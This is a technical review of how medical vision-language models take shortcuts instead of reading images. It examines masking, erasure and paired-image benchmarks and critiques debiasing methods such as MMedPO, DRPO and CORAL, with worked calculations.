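SHOVIR, the benchmark by Ruffini and colleagues, compares what a report generator reports on an untouched chest X-ray with what it reports on the same X-ray with particular regions hidden. It uses X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR that come with boxes around the findings, and the researchers added a CheXpert disease label to each box.

For example, a model might correctly report an effusion at the bottom of a patient's right lung and a pneumothorax at the top of the left. The researchers then hide the effusion. If the model still reports it, they call this a direct shortcut, because the visual evidence for the effusion is gone. If they instead hide only the pneumothorax and the model stops reporting the effusion, they call this a contextual shortcut, because the model was relying on the pneumothorax to detect the effusion.

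Ruffini and colleagues tested eight models and found that shortcut behaviour varied substantially between architectures and between the two datasets. The models with the best reports on untouched images did not necessarily rank highest for grounding, so a developer who picks a model by report quality may get one that relies less on the evidence. Because results differed between datasets, a model's score on one hospital's images may also not hold for another's.

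Evidence of a direct shortcut doesn't identify the cue the model used. It may have followed a stock phrase, a drain elsewhere in the image or another disease. The model can also be expected to report some masked findings simply because it produces false alarms. RadTex, the report generator discussed earlier, reported an effusion in about 26% of the patients who had none. Even if a mask removed every sign of an effusion, a model like that might still report one in roughly a quarter of cases. Persistence after masking is stronger evidence of a shortcut when it clearly exceeds the model's false-alarm rate on X-rays that never showed the finding.

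Relying on context can be reasonable, because a pneumothorax does make an effusion more likely. If the lower chest is hard to read, a reader who no longer sees a pneumothorax should become less confident about the effusion. A similar drop in the model's confidence is better evidence of a shortcut when the effusion is large and obvious, since it should then be identifiable without the pneumothorax.

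### The effect of the mask itself

Models rarely see a black rectangle over part of a lung during training, so a mask may change their output for reasons unrelated to the hidden finding. If masks make a model report fewer findings, SHOVIR will underestimate direct shortcuts, because the hidden finding drops out of the report in response to the mask itself. It will also overestimate contextual shortcuts, because the unmasked finding drops out too. This concern is realistic because the models that used the image in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues answered "no" to questions about findings when given random noise.

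Masking a region of the same size elsewhere in the image helps to measure the disturbance caused by masking itself. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that changed in the masking test by Lotfinia and colleagues. The comparable region in that test was usually the mirror image of the marked one.

| System | Marked region hidden | Comparable region hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
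| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 18.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 4.0 |
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 6.3% | 2.8% | 3.5 |

(Gemma's difference covers only the cases that it answered under both masks.)

For Qwen, masking the comparable region changed almost as many answers as masking the evidence, so most of its 17.5% does not reflect grounding. For the other two multimodal models, masking the evidence clearly had a larger effect. However, the correction can be too large because some diseases affect both lungs. With pulmonary oedema, masking the comparable region changed between 33% and 58% of the multimodal models' correct answers, and at least some of that region probably showed oedema too.

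Two radiologists read the same kind of masked images for 100 patients who had a finding. Hiding the marked region changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's, compared with 20.5% to 27.7% for the three multimodal models. By the definition of a direct shortcut, the second radiologist used shortcuts in almost 87% of the cases they had answered correctly.

A better explanation is that the boxes left evidence uncovered. One radiologist judged that only 50 of the 100 boxes covered the main location of the finding. For those 50, one radiologist changed 62.2% of their correct answers and the other changed 24.4%, while the models changed between 18.9% and 35.9% of theirs. The researchers had also asked the radiologists to judge from the rest of the image when a box covered what they needed. Any benchmark that relies on boxes, including SHOVIR, will probably count some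 sound inferences from the remaining evidence as shortcuts.

The effect also depended on the finding. Hiding the marked region changed at most 4% of any of these systems' correct answers about lung opacity, but 69.7% of MedGemma's answers about oedema. A model's overall rate therefore depends partly on which findings the benchmark includes.

### Painting the finding out

Researchers can replace a finding with plausible healthy tissue instead of covering it with a black rectangle. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) did this with colonoscopy pictures, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, and CT and MRI scans. An inpainting program, which fills a gap to match its surroundings, removed the lesion from each image. In a control version, the program filled a patch of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. The question, such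 as "Is there a polyp?", stayed the same.

Gurram's main measure is the evidence sensitivity gap:

ESG = P(absent or refer | lesion erased) − P(absent or refer | control edit)

"Refer" means the model passes the case to a doctor. A model scores 0 if it always answers "present", always answers "absent", or reacts equally to both edits. Without the second term, a model could appear to follow the evidence by answering "absent" more often in general.

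Nine current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, reported between 41.1% and 61.6% of the erased lesions. Their ESG ranged from 0.269 to 0.470, so they responded only partly to the erasures. MedScope-4B, a small model that Gurram trained on edited images, reported 9.6% of the erased lesions and had an ESG of 0.758. These two figures imply that it denied or referred about 15% of the lesions that the control edits left intact.

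The erasures were often imperfect. Two trainee physicians, who didn't know which images Gurram had edited, could barely tell edited from unedited ones (AUC 0.54–0.55), but they still reported the finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. Some of these reports may be ordinary false alarms, and others may reflect secondary signs of disease that the edit left behind. Either way, the pooled 41–62% can't serve as a rate of shortcut use.

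The colonoscopy results are more convincing because the physicians' readings supported those erasures. The current models still reported 45% of the erased polyps, while MedScope-4B reported 1%. If a model with 4 billion parameters can recognise that a polyp is gone, the change isn't too subtle to detect. MedScope-4B was trained on edited images, so it might have learned to spot the editing, but the control edits suggest otherwise. Gurram also painted a ring around intact lesions and found no sign that the model's denials followed the location of the edit. Independent replication would be valuable, because a single researcher evaluated a model built for the same test and the physicians read only 32 erased images.

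Gurram then used linear probes to find out where the remaining errors arose. On one type of edit that MedScope-4B had not seen in training, the probes and the model's answers separated erased from intact lesions about equally well, with AUCs within 0.028 of each other, so the answers used nearly all the information that a linear probe could extract. MedScope-4B also missed 15–20% of real lesions in unedited images, and three other encoders, one of them medical, did no better at separating erasures from control edits. Gurram concludes that perception is the remaining limit for this model.

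Before the training, probes could already separate erased from intact lesions using the underlying model's internal vectors, with an AUC of 0.83–0.87, compared with 0.85–0.90 afterwards. The training barely changed what a probe could read from the vectors, so any improvement probably came from how the model used them. The earlier comparison between MedGemma and its own encoder also pointed to information that the answers didn't reflect. Neither result shows where the nine commercial models lose the evidence, because outsiders can't probe their internal vectors.

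Too few training examples can also cause failures that look like perception problems. On X-rays from a new source, MedScope-4B detected none of 48 pneumothoraxes. Gurram traced this to the first stage of training, which included only four images with a pneumothorax, and to a later stage that made the model less likely to report findings. After retraining with pneumothorax patients in every stage, the model found 53 of 100 in new patients. The encoder could evidently register many of them, but the original model had seen too few examples to learn to report them.

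### Image pairs that models confuse

*MediConfusion* (2024) examines the encoder using pairs of images that medical vision–language models represent as similar although a clinician can tell them apart. Radiologists reviewed the selection. Both images in a pair come with the same question and the same two possible answers, but the correct answer differs. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. *DoubleTake* (2026), which tests a newer method on MediConfusion, reports that the benchmark contains 176 pairs in nine categories, including brain, lung and heart images.

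A model that gives the same answer to both images in a pair always gets one right and one wrong. It scores 50% on single images and 0% on pairs, while random guessing would get 25% of the pairs. A model can therefore score below chance on pairs and still distinguish some images. If it distinguishes the images in 20% of the pairs and repeats its answer in the rest, it scores 20% on pairs but 60% on single images.

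An unchanged answer across a pair of images could mean that the encoder confuses them, but it could equally mean that the model ignores the images and answers from the text. The developers' easy version of the benchmark helps separate these causes. It has the same format but uses pairs that medical vision–language models represent as dissimilar, and GPT-4o got nearly 100% of it right. GPT-4o was clearly using the images, so its trouble with the harder pairs is more likely to come from how it represents them than from ignoring them.

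The comparison is confounded because the easy questions also require less medical knowledge. Some require only recognising which part of the body the image shows. A model might encode the difference between two difficult images but still be unable to identify which one shows the disease. A probe on each model's own vectors for the difficult pairs would distinguish this from a failure to encode the difference.

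The below-chance scores that made MediConfusion known came from 2024 models. Later evidence from other tests still supports a problem with perception. *CheXpercept* (2026) splits chest X-ray reading into successive steps and finds that current models do poorly at the fine details of major lesions, even when the effect of errors in earlier steps is removed. Medical models were consistently worse than general-purpose ones, and the paper suggests that medical training may teach patterns in the text more than it improves vision. If so, poor perception is partly a result of shortcut learning, because training does less to improve a model's vision when the model can lower its loss using the text.

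### Questions about invented findings

*Worse than Random?* (2024) introduced ProbMed, a benchmark that pairs each question about a finding in an image with one about a finding that the same image doesn't show. A model that answers "yes" to everything gets the first question right and fabricates a finding in the second. ProbMed also asks about the type of scan, the organ and the position of the finding, which helps narrow down the problem. A model that can't recognise a chest X-ray has a more basic difficulty than one that correctly identifies the organ and the type of scan but accepts an invented disease.

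Adding the invented findings lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.71% and LLaVA-Med-v1.5's by up to 28.22%. Those figures are also dated, but the always-"yes" behaviour they revealed persists. LLaVA-Med-7B still answered "yes" to every question in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, and current models reported many of the polyps that Gurram had erased.

Passing ProbMed doesn't prove that a model used the image, because the two questions in a pair name different findings, and some findings are more common than others. If the real finding is an effusion and the invented one is free air in the abdomen, a model that has learned how common each is can answer both correctly without the image. In Lotfinia and colleagues' results, a text-only model's probability of "yes" separated true from false statements slightly better than chance over the whole question set (AUC 0.588), but no better than chance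 among questions about the same finding (0.500). Its advantage over chance therefore came entirely from differences between findings.

Gurram points out that the same limitation applies to MedVH, another 2024 benchmark of medical hallucinations, and to MedHEval, because both change the question or the answer options but not the image. A wrong "yes" on such a benchmark reveals a fabrication, but the model may have reached a correct "no" from the text alone. Changing the image while keeping the question fixed, as in a label-controlled swap, removes this limitation.

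### What each test leaves open

| Test | What the researcher changes | Result that indicates a shortcut | Rival explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOVIR, direct | Hides the region showing the finding | The report still states the finding | Evidence outside the box; ordinary false alarms |
| SHOVIR, contextual | Hides another disease and leaves the target visible | The report no longer states the target | Disturbance from the mask; reasonable use of a real association |
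| Erasure with a control edit (Gurram) | Paints out the lesion, or an equal patch elsewhere | The model reports erased lesions nearly as often as intact ones | Remaining signs of disease; an encoder that can't register the change |
| Label-controlled swap (Lotfinia and colleagues) | Substitutes an X-ray with the opposite label | The answer stays the same | Weak encoder; wrong label |
| *MediConfusion* | Shows the other image of a pair with the same question | The model gives both images the same answer | An encoder that confuses the images; missing knowledge |
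| ProbMed | Asks about an invented finding | The model says "yes" to both real and invented findings | Weak encoder; deference to the question |
| Linear probe | Nothing in the input; trains a classifier on the model's vectors | The probe separates the images and the answers don't | Missing knowledge of what the difference means |
| Opposite histories or suggestions | Changes only the accompanying text | None on its own; a false statement that appears only with the matching text points to the history or suggestion | If the statement appears with both versions: a shortcut, a weak encoder or missing knowledge |

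## Debiasing through training data and training objectives

A shortcut helps a model during training only if the cue predicts the answer in the data and the loss rewards following it. Developers can change either the data or the loss, and both count as debiasing, which is any change to data, training or answering meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. Examples of data changes include deleting comparisons with scans that are missing from the data and masking findings that occur together. A shortcut also works on test data from the same source, so a test at another hospital is more informative, but only some of the studies include one.

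### Rebalancing findings and cues

The simplest remedy for a rare finding is to show it more often (resampling) or to multiply its loss by a weight w (reweighting). Both make the finding look more common than it is. A model that minimises the weighted loss learns

learned odds = w × true odds

The earlier example of a finding with 2% prevalence and an AUC of 0.92 shows the effect. The table assumes 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have the finding, and counts an omission as ten times as harmful as a fabrication. A weight of 49 makes the two classes equally common.

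| Weight | Omissions | Fabrications | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 2 | 168 |
| 10 | 8 | 36 | 120 |
| 49 | 3 | 157 | 189 |

(Harm is calculated before rounding.)

The AUC is the same in every row, so changing the weight only trades omissions for fabrications. The best weight here is 10, the ratio of the harms, and balancing the classes completely does more harm than not reweighting them. In practice, extra weight may also help the encoder learn the signs of a rare disease, which would raise the AUC, but a model reporting the disease more often is not evidence that it has learned them.

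Reweighting is also awkward for reports, because giving more weight to a report that mentions a fracture gives more weight to every other sentence in it. CLarGen, the CT system with equal recall for rare and common findings, avoids this by applying the weights to a separate classifier.

To weaken a cue, developers have to balance combinations of the cue a and the diagnosis y. The weight that makes the two independent is

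w(a, y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y)

In the most imbalanced group that Zech and colleagues assembled, 990 pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 10 from the NIH. The formula gives each Mount Sinai case a weight of about 0.5 and each NIH case a weight of 50. The 10 NIH X-rays would count for as much as the other 990, and a network could memorise them. Zech and colleagues instead balanced the two hospitals' pneumonia rates by choosing different patients. This improved the results in Indiana, a small but real test at another hospital.

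Balancing works only against cues the developer has identified. *Mitigating Text Dominance in Medical Vision–Language Learning* examines X-ray classification with many rare findings, where the model receives both text and an image. With the text alone, the average AUC was 0.9955. The paper warns that the text may overlap with the labels the model has to predict. If it does, balancing the findings won't make the model use the image, because the text would reveal both rare and common findings.

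### Synthetic images and masks

An image generator can produce new training examples, whereas counting the same ten X-rays fifty times adds no new patients. Training on Cooke and colleagues' edited X-rays improved classification of most diseases on datasets from other sources, but the classifier also learned that diseases rarely occur together.

*Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, a review by Mehda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), describes a method that adds generated images of rare patient groups. They point out that these images inherit the generator's bias. For example, if a generator has learned that a pneumothorax usually comes with a drain, most of the pneumothorax images it produces will show drains, which will strengthen the shortcut.

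Another approach removes parts of each image. In *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022) recorded where radiologists looked and used the recordings to train an image classifier. They divided each image into 196 patches and kept only the 49 the radiologists had looked at most. They report that the classifier was more accurate than ordinary ones on datasets of 410 mammograms and 1,170 chest X-rays, 268 of which showed a pneumothorax.

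Using radiologists' gaze should help a model ignore a letter in the corner of the image, but radiologists also look at chest drains, so the drain shortcut may remain. Ma and colleagues also add all the original patches back before the last layer to preserve the overall layout, so a cue in a hidden patch can still reach the output.

### MedHallTune's true and false premises

A model can also learn to accept whatever a question assumes. To counter this, Yan and colleagues built MedHallTune, a dataset of more than a million instruction–answer pairs on over 100,000 images from biomedical articles. GPT-4o wrote the pairs from the images and their captions. In about 518,000 pairs, the user assumes something false, such as a ruptured heart wall in an image that shows no rupture, and the answer corrects the mistake. In the other 509,000, the premise is true and the answer is "yes" where possible,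 so a model that always agreed would be wrong about half the time.

GPT-4o filtered the pairs by rereading them without the image and comparing them with the caption, which removed 7.3%. Students checked the test set of 200 images and 2,238 instructions, with physicians supervising the final stage. Nobody checked the training pairs by hand. A caption doesn't mention everything in a figure, so some answers may deny a visible finding, much like the labels that treat an unmentioned effusion as absent.

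GPT-4o also wrote the true and false premises under different instructions, so the two may differ in style. For example, invented findings might sound more dramatic. A model could then learn to answer "no" to questions worded a certain way without using the image. Training a text-only model to distinguish true premises from false ones would measure how well the wording alone predicts which is which. This possibility is worth taking seriously because a text-only model topped the ReXVQA benchmark.

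Yan and colleagues report that fine-tuning on MedHallTune reduced hallucinations in several medical and general models, and improved their answers on other question sets without further training. The second result is more persuasive because the hallucination test has the same image sources and question writer as the training data, and GPT-4o also supplied the reference scores for grading. But better scores on other question sets don't show how the models would handle routine scans from a new hospital.

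### CoMT's diagnostic steps

Report generators can greatly lower their loss by learning stock sentences. In *CoMT*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make the training text harder to imitate without reasoning about the image. GPT-4 split each report into six levels: the type of image, the organ, sizes, the location of abnormalities, symptoms and overall health. Each level became a question, preceded by the answers to all earlier questions. Three medical researchers checked the results twice.

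The main measure was the MediHall score, an average over the sentences in a report. A correct sentence scores 1, a wrong detail such as size or location 0.6, the wrong type of disease 0.3, and a fabricated or omitted disease 0. GPT-4 and Gemini graded each sentence, and doctors decided when the two grades differed.

Jiang and colleagues trained models on X-rays from OpenI, the Indiana University collection, and tested them on both OpenI and MIMIC-CXR, which comes from another hospital.

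| Model | OpenI, original reports | OpenI, CoMT | MIMIC-CXR, original reports | MIMIC-CXR, CoMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 0.393 | 0.427 | 0.275 | 0.341 |
| R2Gen | 0.474 | 0.510 | 0.315 | 0.358 |
| MiniGPT4 | 0.620 | 0.663 | 0.411 | 0.452 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.688 | 0.736 | 0.363 | 0.416 |

CoMT helped every model at both hospitals, but most of the loss from changing hospitals remained. mPLUG-Owl2's score fell by 0.325 with ordinary training and by 0.320 with CoMT, and the drops for R2Gen and MiniGPT4 were also nearly unchanged. Only LLaVA-Med lost noticeably less. CoMT seems to have improved these models in general without making them much less dependent on the hospital.

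More text alone doesn't explain the gains. When GPT-4 rephrased the original reports instead, the OpenI scores mostly fell slightly. Simple changes to the images didn't help much either. Mirroring them lowered the score of a fifth model, XrayGPT, from 0.641 to 0.599, perhaps because a mirrored X-ray no longer matches a report that mentions left and right.

It is less clear that the order of the steps matters, because Jiang and colleagues didn't test the same six questions in a random order or without the earlier answers. Errors could also spread along the chain. In training, the earlier answers are correct, but when the model generates them, a wrong location at step four becomes part of the evidence for step five. Although Jiang and colleagues attribute hallucinations partly to the scarcity of rare diseases, they report no separate results for those diseases.

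A fabricated disease lowers the MediHall score by only a tenth if the report's nine other sentences correctly describe normal anatomy, and an omitted disease leaves no sentence to grade. Two clinicians also rated the reports for faithfulness, completeness and fluency. On OpenI, their ratings for CoMT were 0.006 to 0.076 higher than for the original reports, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Losses that protect the worst-served group

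Developers can leave the data alone and change what the loss counts. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which can be low even if the model fails on a small group. A group-robust loss minimises the loss of the group with the worst results:

L = max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on case i and n_g is the number of cases in group g. Suppose the average loss is 0.1 for pneumothoraxes with a drain and 1.0 for those without, and 80% have a drain. The overall average is 0.28, but the group-robust loss is 1.0. Training then has to improve on the patients without drains, for whom the shortcut fails.

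The developer needs to know each patient's group, and the model must be able to improve on the group. If the encoder cannot detect a small pneumothorax, the loss will keep pushing the model to fit those cases, and the model may memorise them.

The medical contrastive models that Mehda and colleagues review mostly use a related idea, adding a penalty when the embeddings or confidence scores of different demographic groups diverge. FairCLIP, for example, is designed to make the groups' embeddings similarly distributed. CMAC-MMD reportedly cut a disparity by about 48%, but Mehda and colleagues describe that disparity inconsistently, once as a gap in missed skin-lesion diagnoses and once as a zone of uncertainty. These methods target unequal classification accuracy, and the review includes no results on false statements in generated reports.

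A model that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at another. In their review, Mehda and colleagues cite *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), which found that models using demographic shortcuts could appear fair on familiar data but lose accuracy and fairness in new populations. They conclude that removing a shortcut to satisfy a fairness measure at the original hospital can make a model worse elsewhere.

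### Training against the question

For medical VQA, the shortcut to remove is often in the question. One kind of training adds a second model that sees only the question, and trains the main model's question encoder to make this second model fail:

L = L_answer(image, question) − λ L_answer(question only)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss discourages the encoder from keeping information in the question that predicts the answer by itself, but that information may also be needed to understand the question. If "effusion" predicts "yes", the encoder can lower its loss by discarding information about the word, and then the model can no longer identify which finding the question is about.

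A gentler alternative keeps the question-only model and adds its prediction to the main model's during training:

log P(answer) = s(answer; image, question) + log P(answer | question) − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as the split between the language prior and the image's contribution. The question-only model already accounts for the base rate, so the main model's score s only has to learn what the image adds.

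When the model is in use, the developer can drop the training prior or replace it with a local one. Suppose 80% of the training answers were "yes" and an unreadable scan gives no evidence. An ordinary model gives "yes" a probability of 80%. The main model alone gives it 50%, or 20% when combined with the prior of a clinic where 20% of patients have the finding. This works only if the question-only model has captured the whole language prior and the main model has learned none of it.

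Counterfactual training penalises answers that stay the same when the image changes. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* traces both this method and question-only training to work on everyday photographs, and its own method, CORAL, applies counterfactual training to medicine. Preference training can also use altered images.

### MMedPO's preferences between images

The DPO loss that Banerjee and colleagues used against invented comparisons teaches a model to prefer one report over another for the same image. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *MMedPO*, added pairs in which the text stays the same and the image changes. Their loss, in the notation of the earlier formula, is

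L = − s log σ(β [log (π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)) − log (π(y₋ | x*) / π₀(y₋ | x*))])

In the first kind of pair, x* is the original image x, y₊ is the correct answer and y₋ is a plausible hallucination. To get y₋, GPT-4o picks the worst of several answers from the model being trained, or writes one if none is bad enough. In the second kind, y₊ and y₋ are the same correct text, and x* is the image with noise over the suspected lesion. The loss falls when hiding the lesion makes the text less probable, which is close to what visual grounding means.

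The weight s gives more influence to pairs that seem clinically important. For hallucinated answers, the weight is a score produced by a debate among three medical language models. For noisy images, it is the confidence of MedKLIP, which locates the lesion.

Zhu and colleagues started from LLaVA-Med-1.5. The table gives accuracy on closed questions and ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the radiologist's report.

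| Training | SLAKE | VQA-RAD | IU X-Ray, ROUGE-L | MIMIC-CXR, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 64.0% | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| DPO | 62.0% | 64.7% | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| MMedPO | 73.1% | 66.5% | 29.5 | 11.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.6% | 64.3% | 28.9 | 10.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then DPO | 69.5% | 64.3% | 30.0 | 10.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then MMedPO | 75.2% | 67.6% | 30.1 | 13.2 |

MMedPO's headline gain of 51.7% on report generation looks much smaller when compared with ordinary fine-tuning. On IU X-Ray, fine-tuning raises ROUGE-L from 10.3 to 28.9, and MMedPO then adds only 0.1 more than DPO does. Most of the apparent improvement there could come from the model learning how the reports are written. The gain on SLAKE is larger and remains after fine-tuning.

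Another comparison in the paper casts doubt on the explanation that hiding the lesion taught the model to rely on it. When Zhu and colleagues spread the noise over the whole image instead, the average scores fell by only 0.07 to 1 point on the four datasets. If the explanation were right, the location of the noise should have mattered more. The model may instead have learned to make any report less probable when the image looks damaged. Hiding one lesion also lowers the probability of the whole report, including sentences about parts of the body that are still visible.

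None of these scores measures hallucinations in reports or whether answers change correctly when the image changes. In the main comparisons, no model is trained on one hospital's data and tested on another's, so the results can't distinguish better grounding in the image from a better fit to each dataset.

### DRPO's extra weight for rare domains

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the rebalancing problem. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, samples several answers to each question and gives each one an advantage:

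A = (r − mean reward for the question) / standard deviation

where r is the answer's reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If most questions are about one type of image, they dominate the training.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *QoQ-Med*, divided the advantage by a factor for each domain, meaning a type of image such as MRI or mammography:

T = max(√N × μ, ε)

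N is the number of questions from the domain in the current batch, μ is their average reward, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The same formula gives a second factor for clusters of questions with similar rewards within each domain. The researchers call the method domain-aware relative policy optimisation (DRPO).

Suppose a batch has 400 chest X-ray questions with an average reward of 0.8 and 25 ultrasound questions with an average of 0.4. The factors are 16 and 2, so an ultrasound answer gets eight times the weight. The chest X-rays still have more influence in total, but their advantage shrinks from 16 to 1 in number of questions to 2 to 1 in total weight. (The calculation leaves out the cluster factor and a final rescaling.)

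The extra weight cannot help with a finding that the model never reports. If every sampled answer misses the finding and earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and stays zero after weighting. Mislabelled questions tend to earn low rewards, so DRPO may treat them as difficult cases and give them more influence.

Across eight types of image, macro-F1, which counts every label equally, averaged 0.200 with GRPO and 0.286 with DRPO, an increase of 43%. DRPO's score was 22% higher than that of the best alternative, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that needs more compute and scored 0.234. The largest gains over GRPO were on MRI (0.396 to 0.652) and mammography (0.058 to 0.253), while pathology fell from 0.404 to 0.303. Dai and colleagues say that DRPO did best on seven of the eight types, but in their results it was also behind another method on eye images, so it did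 best on six.

For chest X-rays, macro-F1 rose only from 0.096 to 0.125, which is still very low. DRPO balances image types and difficulty levels rather than individual findings, so it doesn't directly correct a low prior for fractures. The researchers trained and evaluated the model on the same collection of 30 datasets, and the comparison doesn't include data from a new hospital.

Correct diagnoses account for 60% of the reward, and another 20% depends on visual evidence, measured by how well a box drawn by the model overlaps with the marked lesion. Only the best box counts, so this part of the reward doesn't penalise extra boxes. A good box also doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on what is inside it. In one example, the model correctly identified a pacemaker in its reasoning but answered "No finding" instead of "Support devices".

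### CORAL's reward for changing the answer

CORAL, published in July 2026, builds the image test into the reward. It starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and uses GRPO with the reward

r = 1[answer is correct] + 0.5 × 1[answer changes when a similar image replaces the original]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The aim is to make it costly to answer from the question alone.

In the earlier example with 80% "yes" answers, a reward for correctness alone pushed a model that ignores the image towards always saying "yes". Let p again be its probability of saying "yes", and suppose its answers for the two images are independent. The new expected reward is

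0.2 + 0.6p + 0.5 × 2p(1 − p) = 0.2 + 1.6p − p²

This is highest at p = 0.8, so the bonus removes the incentive to exaggerate the base rate. But the model still ignores the image. It earns 0.84 instead of 0.80 by varying its guesses, and it would have to read the image to earn much more. When it has to give its most likely answer, it will say "yes" every time.

The bonus also depends on how the researchers chose the substitute image. For each training question, they used CLIP to find the most similar image with a different stored answer. But that answer was to the substitute's own question. Suppose the original question is "Is there an effusion?" and the answer is "yes". The substitute might be an X-ray stored with the question "Is the heart normal?" and the answer "no". That patient may have an effusion too. If so, a model that correctly answers "yes" to the original question for both images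 gets a reward of 1, while one that wrongly changes its answer for the second image gets 1.5.

The paper doesn't report checking the original question against the substitute image, so it is unclear how often the right answer stayed the same in the 5,778 training pairs. The pairs had an average similarity of 0.967, and some had a similarity of 1.00 after rounding. Medical VQA datasets often contain several questions about the same image, so unless the researchers removed duplicates, some substitutes may have been the original image. Even when the right answer does change, the bonus rewards any different answer, so a model that is wrong about both images still earns 0.5 if its two answers differ.

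A safer reward would require the right answer for both images in pairs like those of Lotfinia and colleagues, where the same question has a different labeled answer for each image. A yes/no model that ignored the images would then get exactly one of the two right whichever answer it guessed, so it could not increase its reward by favoring the more common answer.

The main test compared CORAL with the base model and the two MedVLThinker models on 400 questions, 100 each from PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. "Shuffled" here means the researchers cut the image into small squares and rearranged them.

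| Measure | Base model | Text-only training | Image–text training | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real image | 56.5% | 56.3% | 58.8% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy, blank image | 43.5% | 44.8% | 46.3% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy, shuffled image | 43.8% | 45.8% | 48.8% | 46.8% |
| Accuracy, no image | 34.5% | 47.0% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| Wrong with real, right with shuffled | 14.0% | 16.5% | 13.3% | 6.0% |
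| Same answer for real and shuffled | 51.8% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 69.8% |

CORAL was 6.7 points more accurate than the base model, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 12.5. The share of cases it got wrong with the real image but right with the shuffled one fell by 8 points, and that interval also excludes zero. Neither MedVLThinker model improved significantly on either measure.

The other rows are harder to explain by better use of the image. CORAL's accuracy rose by 7.5 points with a blank image, slightly more than with the real one, so the whole improvement could have come from the text. Without any image, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 50.8%. Some of that rise may have come from the model answering more often, because the base model did much worse with no image than with a blank one. Still, the real image now adds 12.5 points over no image, down from 22.

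The share of answers that stayed the same after shuffling rose from 51.8% to 69.8%, the opposite of what the bonus was meant to achieve. This also accounts for much of the best result, the drop in cases where the model was wrong with the real image and right with the shuffled one, because a model that changes its answer less often has fewer chances to make that error. If those cases had fallen only in proportion to the number of changed answers, they would have dropped from 14.0% to 8.8%, which is about two-thirds of the observed reduction. The remaining third suggests that the changes CORAL makes are more often in the right direction. Useful changes, where the model was right with the real image and wrong with the shuffled one, also fell, from 26.8% to 22.5%.

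It is also unclear what the models saw in the shuffled condition. The figures for the base model and both MedVLThinker models match those Zafar and colleagues had published in *Beyond Accuracy*, where a shuffled image meant a different image from the same benchmark. The two papers share a first author and probably used the same outputs, so one of the descriptions may be wrong. The difference matters because a different image can have the same correct answer, while a scrambled one may not support any answer. The main results also omit accuracy with similar substitute images, the condition closest to the training.

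Three of the four test benchmarks also supplied training data. One of these, PMC-VQA, showed the only significant gain in accuracy, 15 points. On VQA-RAD, which supplied no training data, accuracy rose by 6 points (interval −6 to 18), and the share of cases answered wrongly with the real image but correctly with the shuffled one fell by 14 points (interval 8 to 21). This drop is the best evidence that some of the effect carries over to new data, but it was not measured at a named new hospital.

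The study also lacks the most useful baseline, a model trained in the same way on the same questions without the bonus. The base model had no such training, and the MedVLThinker models used different data. The improvement in accuracy may therefore come from the extra training rather than the bonus. CORAL answers directly, while the others write out their reasoning, which could also affect the results.

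In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the base model, a smaller version of it and the two MedVLThinker models on 500 questions from each of ten benchmarks, replacing the images with similar ones. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. The experiment did not include CORAL, so it is evidence of the problem but not of the method's effect.

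The contrast doesn't measure how much less the models use medical images. Two similar chest X-rays may both show an effusion, so the same answer can be right for both, whereas two similar charts will usually contain different numbers. The models also had less accuracy to lose on the medical questions. In the main test, the base model scored 56.5% with the real image and 43.5% with a blank one, so even a complete loss of visual information would probably have lowered its accuracy by only about 13 points. A fairer comparison would use substitute images that are known to change the right answer, and would divide each loss in accuracy by the accuracy the original image had added.

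### Whether fine-tuning can remove an earlier bias

Most of these methods adjust an already trained model, so they would help little if the bias in its image encoder were permanent. Mehda and colleagues state in their abstract that fine-tuning does not remove bias from the alignment of images and text, so debiasing has to happen during pretraining. But later in the review, they call this a strong hypothesis based on a small set of models and a workshop report.

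An audit of four CLIP-based chest X-ray models tested several kinds of fine-tuning, from training a simple classifier on frozen features to updating every parameter. Accuracy rose each time, while the gaps between demographic groups stayed the same or widened. The result from updating every parameter is the informative one, because training only a classifier leaves the bias in the frozen features unchanged.

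Even that case shows only that ordinary fine-tuning did not close the gaps. Its loss didn't reward closing them, and the fine-tuning data may have contained the same regularities. The audit also measured fairness in classification rather than hallucination. In Palepu and Beam's printed-symbol experiment, by contrast, further training on clean images removed much of the effect of one artificial shortcut in their CLIP-style model, though not in the CNN.

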